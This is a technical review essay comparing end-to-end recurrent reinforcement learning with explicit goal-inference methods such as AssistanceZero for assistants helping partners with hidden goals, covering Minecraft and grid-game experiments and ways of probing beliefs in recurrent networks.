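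This loss uses the true goal, so the best PPO assistant was not trained on reward alone. But the label acts directly on the choice of block, and the network doesn't have to output any belief. Laidlaw and colleagues say the loss gives the assistant a training signal when it picks a useful cell but the wrong block type, which they say would otherwise get a reward of 0. Under the edit-distance rule, the reward should be −1, since someone has to break the wrong block before placing the right one. Either value leads to the same conclusion in the arithmetic above, because the untrained policy would still lose about 0.44 points per block if a wrong type in a house cell got a reward of 0.

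Laidlaw and colleagues did test goal prediction in PPO, by adding an output like AssistanceZero's with the same loss. Their appendix lists 21 PPO variants, which include five pairs that differ only in this loss. The scores are the percentage of the house that the assistant built:

| PPO variant | Without goal-prediction loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| No LSTM, own-action reward, block-placing loss | 7.2 | 2.8 |
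| No LSTM, own-action reward | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| No LSTM, shared reward, block-placing loss | 0.3 | −3.0 |
| LSTM, own-action reward, block-placing loss | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| LSTM, shared reward, block-placing loss | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Adding goal prediction cut the best run's score by more than half, and the most it improved any run was 0.6 points. The simplest auxiliary-loss design, a recurrent assistant with the shared reward and only the goal-prediction loss, built 0.1%.

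A goal output alone therefore did not rescue PPO, although the network may still have learned about the goal. The prediction loss can train the shared layers to represent the house very well, but the policy output still has to learn from noisy returns how to use that representation. A policy that has already learned to leave the blocks alone gets little experience of using it. Liu and colleagues described a similar circular problem for asking questions.

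The appendix also conflicts with the main results. In the main table, the PPO assistant without an LSTM that was rewarded only for its own actions built 3.5% of the house, with a margin of 0.7. The appendix gives 0.0%, with a margin of 0.0, for what appears to be the same configuration. The other two scores also differ, with 74.0% of the house completed against 71.6%, and 200 human actions against 201. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, which is in both the preprint and the published version. The numbers could come from two training runs with different random seeds, or one could be a mistake.

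The mismatch matters most for comparisons between PPO variants. The block-placing loss added either 3.7 or 7.2 points, depending on which number is right. If two runs of one configuration can differ by 3.5 points, some of the drop from 7.2% to 2.8% could also be luck. The gap between PPO and AssistanceZero is much too large for the mismatch to matter. The appendix has no rows for the two simplest PPO assistants, so their scores of 0.0% and 2.2% can't be checked there.

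### Was recurrent PPO a fair baseline?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested 11 recurrent PPO assistants, including the one in the main table, and none built more than 0.8% of the house. The failure was consistent, but the variants shared most of their design.

The policy and the value estimate shared one recurrent network, the arrangement that failed for Ni and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues gave the value loss a weight of only 0.01, which should have reduced the problem. When they removed that loss from two recurrent assistants, one score rose from −1.1% to 0.8%, and the other fell from −0.3% to −4.2%. But removing the loss also removes the trained estimate of future returns, which PPO uses to reduce noise. A better test would give the policy and the value estimate separate recurrent networks.

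Beck and colleagues found a weakness in policies that receive the current state only through their memory. It probably doesn't apply to the Minecraft network, because a connection around each LSTM layer lets the current state bypass the memory.

The length of the training sequences can't explain the gap either, because PPO and AssistanceZero both used sequences of 64 steps, in which the human model places or breaks about nine blocks.

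### How AssistanceZero learns

AssistanceZero trains its four outputs with separate loss terms. With the weights that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the loss at each step is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi\big) + 0.01\,(\hat V - G)^2 - 3\log \hat p(\theta \mid h) - \log \hat p(a^H \mid h) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h) \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big).$$

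The first term trains the policy to match the search's choices, and the second trains the value estimate $\hat V$ to match the actual return $G$. The third and fourth are the log losses for predicting the goal and the human's next action. The last term limits how much the goal prediction changes during training.

The goal output treats the 1,100 cells separately, so it can't express how they depend on each other. If the walls are equally likely to be all stone or all wood, it can give every wall cell a 50% chance of stone, but it can't show that the cells will match. This hurts the search less than it otherwise would because the reward for one block depends only on that block's cell, and the network makes a new prediction after each imagined action. If the imagined human places stone in one wall, the network can raise the probability of stone for all the walls.

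The goal prediction also removes much of the noise that hampers PPO. If the network predicts that a block is correct with probability $\hat p$, the expected reward for placing it is $2\hat p - 1$. At $\hat p = 0.6$, the search immediately scores the block at +0.2, whereas PPO would receive a series of +1s and −1s. This only works if the prediction is good, but the network can learn from labels on every cell while the assistant is still doing nothing useful, because the human model keeps building.

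Laidlaw and colleagues remove another source of noise by scoring the assistant's own block with the belief held before the human's simultaneous action. Using the belief held afterwards would give the same score on average, because the assistant chose its action without knowing $\theta$, but it would add randomness from the human action that the search sampled.

For each decision during training, the search runs 100 simulations from the current history. At each simulated step, it picks the assistant action with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus, which is larger for actions that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. The human's action and the reward come from the network's predictions. When the search reaches a history it hasn't seen before, it uses the network's value estimate for the rest of the episode and updates the averages along the path. After the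 simulations, the policy's training target gives the highest probability to the actions the search picked most often.

The search has no more information about the goal than the policy does, because both work from the history. This avoids the problem that a student sometimes can't reproduce the actions of a teacher with access to the hidden state. If the goal is still unclear, the search can select waiting, and the policy can learn to do the same.

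Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal output tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and the penalty on changing goal predictions addresses this. The overfitting probably occurred because they ran 256 games in parallel and collected only 64 steps from each between updates. A full episode therefore took about 23 rounds of training, and the network kept training on much the same few hundred houses. The penalty compares the network's current prediction for a stored history with the prediction it made when that history was collected. It doesn't discourage the assistant from changing its belief within an episode as the person reveals more of the house.

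### A recurrent policy that works without search

With search switched off at test time, AssistanceZero was just a recurrent network that mapped the history to actions, and it still built 27.3% of the house. It had six convolutional blocks, two LSTM layers and a policy output, the same basic architecture as the recurrent PPO assistant that built nothing.

A network of this kind can therefore hold a policy that infers enough about the goal to be useful. Recurrent PPO failed because training didn't find such a policy, not because the network was too small or lacked an explicit belief. This is the experiments' most important result for choosing between the two designs, since it suggests that the benefit of the explicit belief came during training.

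When the test included search, the assistant ran only 20 simulations per action, about as many as an older graphics card could manage in real time. The game has thousands of possible actions, so 20 simulations may not be enough to improve on a well-trained policy. Search might still help with more simulations or on houses unlike those in training.

Users can repeat the test with the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, by setting the number of simulations to 1, which makes the assistant sample its actions directly from the policy network. The code's instructions recommend this setting for computers without a graphics card. The included assistant's checkpoint is numbered 2,000, but the paper lists 500 training iterations, so the assistant may have trained for longer than the paper lists.

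Two further ablations changed AssistanceZero's training:

| Measure | Full method | No LSTM | No penalty on changing goal predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by the assistant (%) | 25.2 ± 4.6 | −0.6 ± 5.2 | 18.1 ± 5.1 |
| Human's actions | 154 ± 9 | 192 ± 11 | 167 ± 10 |
| House completed (%) | 77.5 ± 3.2 | 69.0 ± 3.6 | 76.8 ± 2.6 |

These margins are about three times as wide as in the main results, which would fit a test of around 100 episodes. Removing the LSTM still clearly hurt performance. The effect of the penalty is less certain, because removing it made performance 7.1 points worse and the combined margin on that difference is about 6.9.

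Removing the LSTM ruined AssistanceZero but slightly improved PPO, which is odd. An assistant without memory can still see the half-built house and which player last changed each cell, and the PPO results suggest that this is enough for a little help. My best explanation is that goal labels train the LSTM to keep evidence about the house, while PPO's returns give it almost no guidance, so it leaves PPO with more weights to fit. The ablations don't test this directly. Removing the LSTM also makes the network two layers shallower, but this was true for both methods.

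### What the comparison mixes together

AssistanceZero and the best PPO assistant differ in at least eight ways:

| | Best PPO assistant | AssistanceZero |
|---|---|---|
| Goal labels | Only for blocks it places, fading out over two million steps | For every cell, throughout training |
| Labels for the human's next action | No | Yes |
| What trains the policy | Returns from its own actions | Choices of a search with 100 simulations |
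| Rewards used to judge actions | Actual rewards | Mostly expected rewards under the predicted goal |
| Data for each update | The latest 16,384 steps, used three times | 65,536 steps drawn from the latest 262,144 |
| Total experience | About 4.9 million steps | About 8.2 million steps |
| Memory | None | LSTM |
| Reward | The assistant's own actions | Both players' actions |

In the ablations, AssistanceZero's policy does as well without search at deployment, so that search doesn't explain its performance. Goal labels aren't enough on their own, at least when they only train an extra output in a PPO agent. Memory isn't enough either, although AssistanceZero needs it.

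Replacing reward with a supervised target is not enough either. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the human model's actions in 10,000 episodes without seeing the goal, then used its confident predictions as the assistant's actions. They also fine-tuned this network on the recorded actions of the experienced helper, who hadn't seen the goal either. With a more capable human model that completes 90% of a house alone, these assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house respectively, while AssistanceZero built 26.0%. But the fine-tuned assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to learn from, so its low score may be due to a lack of data. AssistanceZero also did better than the fine-tuned assistant in the small study with real players.

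The experiments don't separate the effects of the search's recommendations, the expected rewards, and the reuse of old data. The first two are hard to separate within AssistanceZero, because the search needs some estimate of the goal to score imagined actions. But a designer could use expected rewards without search by training a PPO assistant with a reward of $2\hat p - 1$ for each block in place of the actual +1 or −1. The assistant would still be an end-to-end policy at deployment. If it learned to build, the main benefit of the goal prediction would be less noise in the reward. If it still did nothing, the search would seem more important.

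### The missing belief-input experiment

In every PPO run with goal prediction, the prediction was an extra output beside the policy. No PPO run received a learned belief as input, so the Minecraft results don't test the design of Humplik and colleagues, in which a separately trained belief network feeds an ordinary policy. The released code has documented commands for training AssistanceZero, the human models and the imitation-based assistants, but none for training a PPO assistant or passing a belief to one.

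This experiment would be fairly easy to set up because the network already has an input for the goal block type in each cell, which the human models use. An experimenter could fill that input with probabilities from a goal predictor and train the rest of the network with PPO, blocking the reward gradients from the predictor. A score near 27% would suggest that the assistant mainly needed a good belief, and that tree search was one of several ways to use it. A score near 7% would suggest that PPO can't learn to act on the belief even when it doesn't have to learn the inference. A fair test would use the same amount of experience as AssistanceZero and several random seeds.

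*More Than Irrational* (2025) comes closer to this combination in a different setting. Its algorithm trains an assistance policy with PPO alongside a particle filter, which represents uncertainty as a set of weighted guesses. Each guess about the user's hidden parameters has its own set of guesses about the user's cognitive state. The algorithm is designed to help people whose beliefs about the world are biased, so its results don't show how the combination would perform with a hidden house.

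As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the Minecraft ablations. The closest follow-up is Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, which presents an open-source Minecraft assistant based on the AssistanceZero setup. After each episode, the system trains an updated assistant on a recording of the player. Gensyn describes it as an early demo and gives no measured comparison with PPO or with a version without goal prediction. Gensyn has since applied the same idea to programming in CodeAssist, which learns from whether users keep, edit or delete its suggestions.

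*MindZero* (2026) tests explicit goal inference in a smaller building task. A helper watches someone who wants to put together two blocks of particular colours, generates its own hypotheses about which blocks they are, and has to help before the person finishes. The score is how much sooner the person completes the task. As in Minecraft, waiting too long makes the help useless, and committing early to the wrong goal can hurt performance a lot.

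## Smaller experiments with partners whose goals are hidden

The Minecraft game has so many possible houses, actions and steps that its results can't show which of these made recurrent PPO fail. Several groups have run similar comparisons in much smaller games, most with two to five possible goals. End-to-end training worked in some of these games and failed in others, and the number of goals explains little of the difference.

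### An assistant trained only on reward

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) reports the clearest success for the end-to-end design. Two agents start in the centre of a 5-by-5 grid that contains ten objects of two kinds. One agent, the principal, stands in for the human and knows which kind to collect, but the other, the assistant, doesn't. When either agent collects an object, both receive +1 if it is the right kind and −1 if it isn't. Each episode lasts 10 steps.

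Each agent has an LSTM with 50 units and learns by Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the return of every available action. The assistant sees the grid and the principal's position but receives no rewards as input, and no loss term trains it to predict the target. Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs and tested each on 100 new arrangements of objects. In a second version of the game, the pair lost 0.4 points whenever the principal moved.

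| Agents | Joint reward, free movement | Joint reward, costly movement |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and recurrent assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and assistant that sees the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The recurrent assistant achieved about two thirds of the gain from seeing the target when movement was not penalized, and 86% of it when movement was penalized. In the penalized version, it earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points itself. When movement was not penalized, the assistant without memory moved in 80% of its steps but never collected an object.

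In two further experiments, each agent could see only the cells next to it. In one, the assistant learned to walk alongside the principal until a move revealed the target, and then collected objects on its own. In the other, there was a single object, and the assistant knew the target in only half of the episodes. When it didn't know, it stepped into the principal's view. The principal moved until it could see the object, then took one more step towards it only if the object was worth collecting.

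This amounts to a question and an answer, though neither agent had a messaging channel. The assistant averaged 0.5 points per episode, which is a perfect score if the object is the right kind half the time. But the game had only eight possible cases, and the agents trained on all of them.

Unlike the assistant in the tea example, this one had little reason to stop asking early in training, because the penalty of 0.1 points per move applied only to the principal's moves.

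### What training the simulated human adds

The principal was a learning agent rather than a fixed human model. It learned at the same time as the assistant and shared its reward, so it gained from making the target easy to infer. In the version with a penalty, the assistant could sometimes infer the target from the principal standing still, which works only if the principal would have moved for the other target. A principal that learned alone would have had no reason to signal the target by standing still.

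Joint training therefore gives the assistant clearer evidence than a fixed human model might. Woodward and colleagues didn't train an assistant against a frozen principal, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

The drawback is that the signals may only make sense within the pair. In the experiment where the assistant followed the principal, the agents in a pair tended to make the same first move in every episode, but the direction differed between training runs, so agents from different runs were less compatible.

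In a test with people, the agents first trained on images of a similar game in which the principal wanted either lemons or plums. Ten participants then took the principal's role, each playing 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the assistant, while the assistants averaged 4.6 with the principals they had trained with. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant went for the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games raises the assisted average to 4.7, so the shortfall probably came from misreading people's goals rather than getting in their way.

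### A helper with a single decision

*Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) removed the effect of joint training by using partners that were already trained and didn't know about the helper. Each partner walks to one of four goals on a 7-by-7 grid with an L-shaped wall. The helper watches the first four steps of four episodes, each with a different layout. It then sees the same partner in a new layout and decides once whether to open a shortcut through the wall. Opening it subtracts 1 point from the score, as does every step the partner takes.

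One helper trained end to end with PPO. Two others first trained on recorded behaviour, learning to predict either the partner's next action or its goal, and then trained on reward. These are the mean returns, with the spread where the paper gives one:

| Helper | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Never opens the wall | −5.85 |
| Always opens the wall | −5.19 |
| Decides without having watched the partner | −4.82 ± 0.03 |
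| End to end | −4.66 ± 0.08 |
| Pre-trained to predict actions | −4.59 ± 0.04 |
| Pre-trained to predict goals | −4.59 ± 0.03 |
| Knows the goal | −4.48 ± 0.03 |

The helper's network compresses all its observations of the partner into two numbers. After end-to-end training, partners with the same goal clustered together in this space, although the helper never received a goal label. Reward alone can therefore train a network to represent the partner's goal, even when the partner makes no effort to reveal it.

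The end-to-end helper still achieved less than half of the gain from knowing the goal, while the pre-trained helpers achieved about two thirds. Its results also varied more across the eight random seeds, which Keurulainen and colleagues attribute to greater sensitivity to initialization. If the margins are standard deviations over seeds, the 0.07-point gap is only a little over two standard errors. The pre-trained helpers also trained for 10,000 more steps, which may explain some of their advantage.

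This helper averages its observations over time instead of using a recurrent network. It can't lose early evidence the way an LSTM can, so its shortfall must have another cause. Pre-training on action prediction worked as well as pre-training on goal prediction, so goal labels may not be necessary.

### Inferring a goal by imagining having it

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built the human model out of the agent's own policy. In their games, both players have hidden goals, and the rewards depend on both. An agent's network takes in the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at its partner's goal, and it outputs an action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position, with the guess in the place of its own goal. It then adjusts the guess to make the partner's last action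 more likely:

$$\tilde z = \arg\max_{z}\; \log \pi\big(a^{\text{partner}} \mid s^{\text{partner}},\, z,\, z_{\text{self}}\big).$$

In practice, the agent takes ten small steps towards this maximum after each move, starting from its previous guess, so older evidence has some influence. The method resembles a Bayes update that uses the agent's own policy as the human model, with two simplifications. It passes only the most likely goal to the policy, which in the two-goal example would make an assistant help too early. It also assumes that the partner already knows the agent's goal.

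The comparison included three LSTM agents without a goal estimate. One trained on reward alone. Another had an auxiliary output that predicted the partner's next action, and the third had a separate action predictor whose internal state fed the policy. Raileanu and colleagues trained every type with five random seeds on three games:

- In the coin game, two agents move around an 8-by-8 grid with four coins in each of three colours. They share a reward that rises with the square of the number of coins in each agent's colour and falls with the square of the number in neither colour. The agent with goal inference collected more coins in its partner's colour than in the neutral colour. The other three collected equal numbers of both.
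- In the recipe game, two agents compete for the ingredients of overlapping recipes, with four recipes in all. The agent with goal inference won about 75 to 80% of its games against each of the other three types, which won about 15 to 20%.
- In the door game, one agent has to stand on a switch to let the other reach one of five goals. Goal inference still came out ahead on average, but by less.

The coin game is the most informative about assistance. The two agents with action predictors correctly guessed which of five actions the partner would take next about half the time, so they had learned something about the partner's behaviour. But their policies failed to infer from it which coins the partner wanted. An agent that received the partner's true goal did learn to use it. An explicit goal input was therefore more useful to the policy than a hidden state from which it would have had to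 infer the goal.

The method depends on the partner behaving as the agent would. This assumption was reasonable here because the partners were agents learning the same game. It was weakest in the door game, where each agent had to master both roles before it could use its own policy to interpret its partner's actions, and where inference also took longer. An assistant whose abilities differ from the user's would have no suitable policy of its own for interpreting the user's actions.

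### Learned models of the partner

A learned encoder can replace the borrowed policy. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) adapts variBAD to games with unknown partners by having the decoder predict the partner's future actions, as an assistant's decoder would need to. The belief separately represents the partner's fixed character and a mental state that can change during the game. The policy trains with PPO, and reward gradients don't reach the encoder.

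In the game of chicken, the agent plays 13 rounds against an opponent that swerves after the agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on the opponent's hidden type. The best strategy is to keep swerving until the opponent's behaviour reveals its type, then exploit it. RL² and the agent with the explicit belief both learned this strategy quickly.

In the second, harder game, two agents collect coins of different colours on a 10-by-10 grid for 100 steps and take them to matching banks. The partner may prefer either colour or alternate between them, and the agent does best by collecting what the partner leaves. The explicit-belief agent scored 10.1 and RL² scored 7.7, averaged over three seeds. Two passages in the paper contradict each other about whether RL² beat a policy that couldn't adapt to its partner, but that policy scored 1.3, which indicates that RL² did beat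 it.

Zintgraf and colleagues think RL² struggled because the link between the partner's type and the agent's reward was indirect. In many single-agent tasks, the reward almost identifies the task, but in their experiments it depended on what the partner did next. This problem is harder for assistants because they don't see their rewards.

The two games differed in how much information about uncertainty the policy needed. An earlier method that passes the policy a random sample from the belief failed at chicken but scored 10.2 in the coin-collecting game. Very small differences in the sampled numbers may have destabilized PPO in chicken, where the belief consisted of only a few numbers.

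*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) studies agents that can't fully see what their partners see or do. A recurrent encoder reads only the agent's own observations and actions. During training, a decoder uses the encoder's output to reconstruct the partner's observation and action. The policy receives the encoder's output as an extra input, and the agent runs without the decoder after training.

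One of the three test games resembles an assistance problem. Two agents must each walk to a landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. The partner knows where the agent should go and sends messages in a code that differs from partner to partner. The agent learned to try out its own messages and watch how the partner reacted. After ten steps, its decoder identified the agent's own colour more than 90% of the time. In one episode, the agent started towards the wrong landmark, then changed direction as it gathered more evidence.

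With ten possible partners per game, the agent with the encoder earned higher returns than a recurrent policy without one in all three games, and came closer to the returns of an agent that could see the partner's full history. The size of the gap is hard to judge because the paper shows these returns only as learning curves. The recurrent baseline may also have been weak, because its action and value outputs shared all their hidden layers, as in the agents that failed in Ni and colleagues' experiments.

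A network trained to identify the partner did nearly as well as the encoder in the landmark game with ten partners, but fell well behind when Papoudakis and colleagues combined message codes and walking styles to create 100 partners. Many of those partners probably required the same response despite their different labels. In the same game, reconstructing both the partner's observations and its actions worked better than reconstructing either alone. A variational version with a KL penalty did worse, probably because the penalty removed useful information.

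### Learning from experts with a prediction loss

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a case in which recurrent PPO learned nothing from other agents until they added another loss. Their learner has to infer a hidden rule by watching more skilled agents. This is similar to an assistant's inference problem, but the learner isn't an assistant because it shares no reward with those agents.

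The rule is the order in which to visit three identical tiles on a 13-by-13 grid. The first tile always gives a reward of +1, and each later tile gives +1 if visited in the right order and -1.5 if not. Without an added loss, PPO reached a maximum return of 1 in all five runs because it learned to visit one tile and stop. A second group of learners was also trained to predict the next image of the grid, and most of them eventually outscored the experts. They learned to wait while an expert tested the order and took the penalties, then to follow the expert.

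Ndousse and colleagues explain the failure with the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the return that follows action $a_t$. If the learner earns nothing in an episode, every $R_t$ is zero, so the update is zero no matter what the expert did. A prediction loss still produces a gradient, because the learner has to anticipate the expert's moves to predict the next image.

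This can't be the whole explanation for their own game, where the first tile always gives a reward. Penalties probably matter too. Three tiles allow only two orders, so a learner that guesses after the first tile gains 1 or loses 1.5 with equal probability, an average loss of 0.25. A wrong guess reveals the order, so a competent agent could soon recover the loss, but a learner that can't yet use that information does better by stopping.

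Some of the benefit may also have come from better image processing rather than from modelling the experts. A simpler loss, which required the network only to reconstruct the current image and not to predict what the expert would do, helped too, though less.

### When end-to-end training worked

| Task | Possible goals or partner types | Length | Partner | End-to-end result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
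| Collecting objects | 2 | 10 steps | Learns jointly | 67–86% of the gain from knowing the target |
| Opening a shortcut | 4 | One decision after 16 observed steps | Fixed | 47% of the gain from knowing the goal |
| Chicken | 3 | 13 rounds | Fixed | As good as an explicit belief |
| Coins and banks | 3 | 100 steps | Fixed | 7.7, against 10.1 with an explicit belief |
| Coin game | 3 | 10 steps each | Learns jointly | Ignored the partner's goal |
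| Tiles in a hidden order | 2 | Repeated circuits | Expert | Stopped after one tile |

How much reward an agent loses by acting before it has learned to infer anything predicts these results better than the number of goals does. PPO failed with two possible orders and partly succeeded with four goals. In the object-collecting game, a random object is worth 0 on average if both kinds are equally common. A helper that always opens the wall scores 0.66 points more than one that never does. In both cases, training gives the agent no reason to stop acting while its inferences are still poor. By contrast, a random guess at the next tile loses 0.25 immediately, and an untrained Minecraft assistant loses far more with each block.

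This suggests starting with small penalties and raising them as the assistant improves. Ndousse and colleagues trained their experts this way, although they also used the prediction loss.

The coin game doesn't fit this pattern. A coin that isn't in the agent's own colour is about as likely to help as to hurt, so guessing loses little reward on average, yet the recurrent agents never learned to tell their partner's colour from the neutral one. A plausible reason is that the reward is noisy. It arrives only at the end and depends on the squared totals of both agents' coins, so the effect of one good choice is hard to detect. The agents could also earn a fair amount by collecting their own colour, whereas the assistant in the object-collecting game had no goal of its own to pursue instead.

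Rewards from a partner's actions also caused problems for Woodward and colleagues. When their agents trained on images, 75% of the runs with the original algorithm collapsed. They changed the algorithm so that a shared network estimated the value of the situation and each agent evaluated only its own actions. This lowered the failure rate to 64%, which is still high for a game with two goals.

RL² performed as well as the method with an explicit belief over 13 rounds of chicken, but worse over 100 steps of collecting coins. Both games had three partner types. Longer episodes may make end-to-end training harder, but the games also differed in how directly the partner's type affected the reward, so length may not be the cause.

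Joint training was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. RL² learned to exploit fixed opponents at chicken, while agents that learned together with a shared reward failed in the coin game. A direct test would be to freeze a principal that learned to play the object-collecting game alone, then train a new assistant with it. This principal would still reveal its target whenever it collected an object, so a recurrent assistant would probably learn to help when movement has no penalty. The assistant might do much worse when movement is penalized, because a principal that hasn't learned to signal would give it less information about the target.

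## Decoding goals and partner traits from recurrent networks

An assistant's actions don't reveal whether its memory holds a belief about the goal, because a simple habit such as copying the person's last move can also be helpful. To find out, researchers read quantities from a trained network's memory. Keurulainen and colleagues' helper provides informal evidence of this kind, since partners with the same goal clustered together in its memory. More careful studies of networks that play slot machines, walk through mazes or cook with a partner show that networks trained on reward alone can store a lot of information about hidden quantities, but few of these studies test whether the network uses it.

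### Training and checking a probe

To train a probe, an experimenter freezes the network, runs it through many episodes, and records its memory $m_t$ together with the true goal. A linear probe gives each goal a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the memory, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\hat p(\theta \mid m_t) = \frac{\exp(w_\theta \cdot m_t + c_\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \exp(w_{\theta'} \cdot m_t + c_{\theta'})}.$$

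Training adjusts only the probe's weights, $w$ and $c$, and the experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new episodes. Probes are usually simple because a powerful one could do the inference itself. If the memory only stored the person's last 20 moves, a large network could compute the posterior from them, even if the policy never computed it.

The best possible accuracy for a probe is often well below 100%. In the two-goal example, an ideal observer who has seen one step names the right goal 75% of the time, so a probe with that score has recovered all the available information about the goal. In small tasks, experimenters can avoid this problem by computing the ideal observer's exact belief and training the probe to predict that belief instead of the goal.

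A probe can score well even if the network has learned nothing, and it is hard to say how well. If one goal is much more common than the others, always guessing it gives a high score. The goal may also be easy to read from the current observation, as when a Minecraft house is half built, so researchers should try the same probe on the network's input. An untrained recurrent network is another useful comparison, because its memory keeps traces of past inputs even with random weights.

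A probe can also memorize its training examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which the experimenter trains the same probe on a control task with random labels. Only memorization can solve the control task, so the quantity of interest is the difference between the two scores, known as selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

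*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how much a comparison with control probes can matter. It used probes to predict the colour of an object from the internal states of six language models, and the right colour was among the top ten predictions at least 82% of the time. But there were only about eight colours, and the control probes did as well or better on all six models. On a word-category task, by contrast, the probes for two models scored at least 93% and the controls at most 20%.

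Even a probe that passes all these tests may have found information that the network doesn't use. For example, an assistant's memory may contain the information that a player always builds the left wall first, even if this never affects what the assistant does. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can score highly on properties a model doesn't need for its task. It also cites Elazar and colleagues, who removed information from a model to see whether its behaviour changed.

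### Changing the memory

An intervention tests more than a probe does because it changes the stored information without changing the observations. Suppose a probe finds a direction in an assistant's memory that tracks the log-odds of goal A in the two-goal example. After one step toward A, the log-odds are 0.98, just below the 1.10 at which helping becomes worthwhile. If the assistant has one last chance to help, shifting its memory along that direction to raise the encoded log-odds by 0.2 should make it help instead of wait. The same shift starting from log-odds of 0 should not change its action. A network that passes both tests is very likely using the log-odds to decide.

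The experimenter should also push the memory by the same amount in random directions, because a large enough push can change an action just by disrupting the memory. A push that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may not use the information or may hold a second copy elsewhere.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find plans in the internal states of a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They then intervened on those states and confirmed that the plans affected the agent's actions. The agent had learned to plan although nothing in its design required it to. The same method could also be used to study an assistant's belief about a goal.

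### Comparing a network with a Bayesian agent

Mikulik and colleagues compared the entire computation of trained LSTM networks with that of Bayes-optimal agents. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, all simple enough for them to program the optimal agent exactly. After training, the networks' predictions and returns were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agent's, even when episodes lasted 30 steps instead of the 20 used in training.

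To compare the internal workings, they treated each agent as a machine with two rules. One rule, $g$, computes the next state from the current state and input, and the other, $f$, computes the output. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some function $\phi$ translates every state of $N$ into a state of $M$ so that

$$\phi\big(g_N(x, s)\big) = g_M\big(x, \phi(s)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad f_N(x, s) = f_M\big(x, \phi(s)\big).$$

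In words, the translated states stay in step whatever the inputs, and the outputs agree. Two machines that simulate each other are computationally equivalent.

Network states can sometimes be translated into Bayesian states but not back. The Bayesian coin predictor keeps only the counts of heads and tails, but a network might store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states. Both translate to "two heads, one tail", so the Bayesian agent can simulate the network. The reverse fails because one Bayesian state would have to translate into two network states.

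Mikulik and colleagues measured how closely real networks met these conditions. They compressed the LSTM's memory, which had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the slot machines, to the two to four dimensions that the Bayesian agent needs. They trained a small network on 500 episodes to translate one agent's state into the other's, and tested it on 500 other episodes. The state error is the average squared difference between the translated state and the other agent's actual state. The output error measures how much the output changes when the translated state replaces the original.

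The Bayesian agent simulated the trained networks with almost negligible error on both measures. When the networks simulated the Bayesian agent, their outputs from translated states were noticeably inaccurate in some tasks. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks' states retained unnecessary distinctions.

The state error alone would have been weak evidence. In the slot-machine tasks, it was often about as low for untrained networks as for trained ones, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own memory state. Compressibility isn't a sign of learning either, since the few dimensions kept for the analysis accounted for 88–97% of the variation in the trained networks' memories and 93–98% in the untrained networks' memories.

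The output test in the harder direction is a kind of intervention, in which Mikulik and colleagues wrote the translated Bayesian state into the LSTM's main dimensions, set the rest to their average values, and ran the network. Those few dimensions were enough to control the behaviour when the response was close to optimal. In other cases, the response may have depended on something in the dimensions they averaged out, which is another possible reason for the asymmetry.

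Kuo and colleagues applied the simulation test to RL² and to their agent with prediction losses. In their agent, the narrow layer after the recurrent layer closely matched the Bayesian states. RL² had a layer of the same size that matched less well, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the close match. The recurrent layer still differed clearly from the Bayesian states in both agents after training, so the prediction losses didn't give it a compact belief.

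They also tested whether the better match came with better transfer. Both agents first trained on slot machines where the best arm was always among the first five of the ten ordinary arms, then moved to machines where it was among the other five. The agent with prediction losses learned the new machines much faster. But it differed from RL² in both how it was trained and what it stored, so the comparison doesn't show that the belief-like layer caused the improvement.

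### Beliefs in networks trained to predict reward

A network's memory can carry information about beliefs without a prediction loss. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained several kinds of recurrent network by Q-learning. They estimated the mutual information between memory and belief, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other, instead of using a linear probe.

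In one task, an agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the end of a 50-step corridor, and must remember this until it gets there. The network's mutual information with the belief rose during training along with the return, with a correlation of 0.82. It reached about 6.5 bits in the best networks, close to the maximum of 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest return. The LSTM had trouble with this task and had much less information about the belief than the other types of network.

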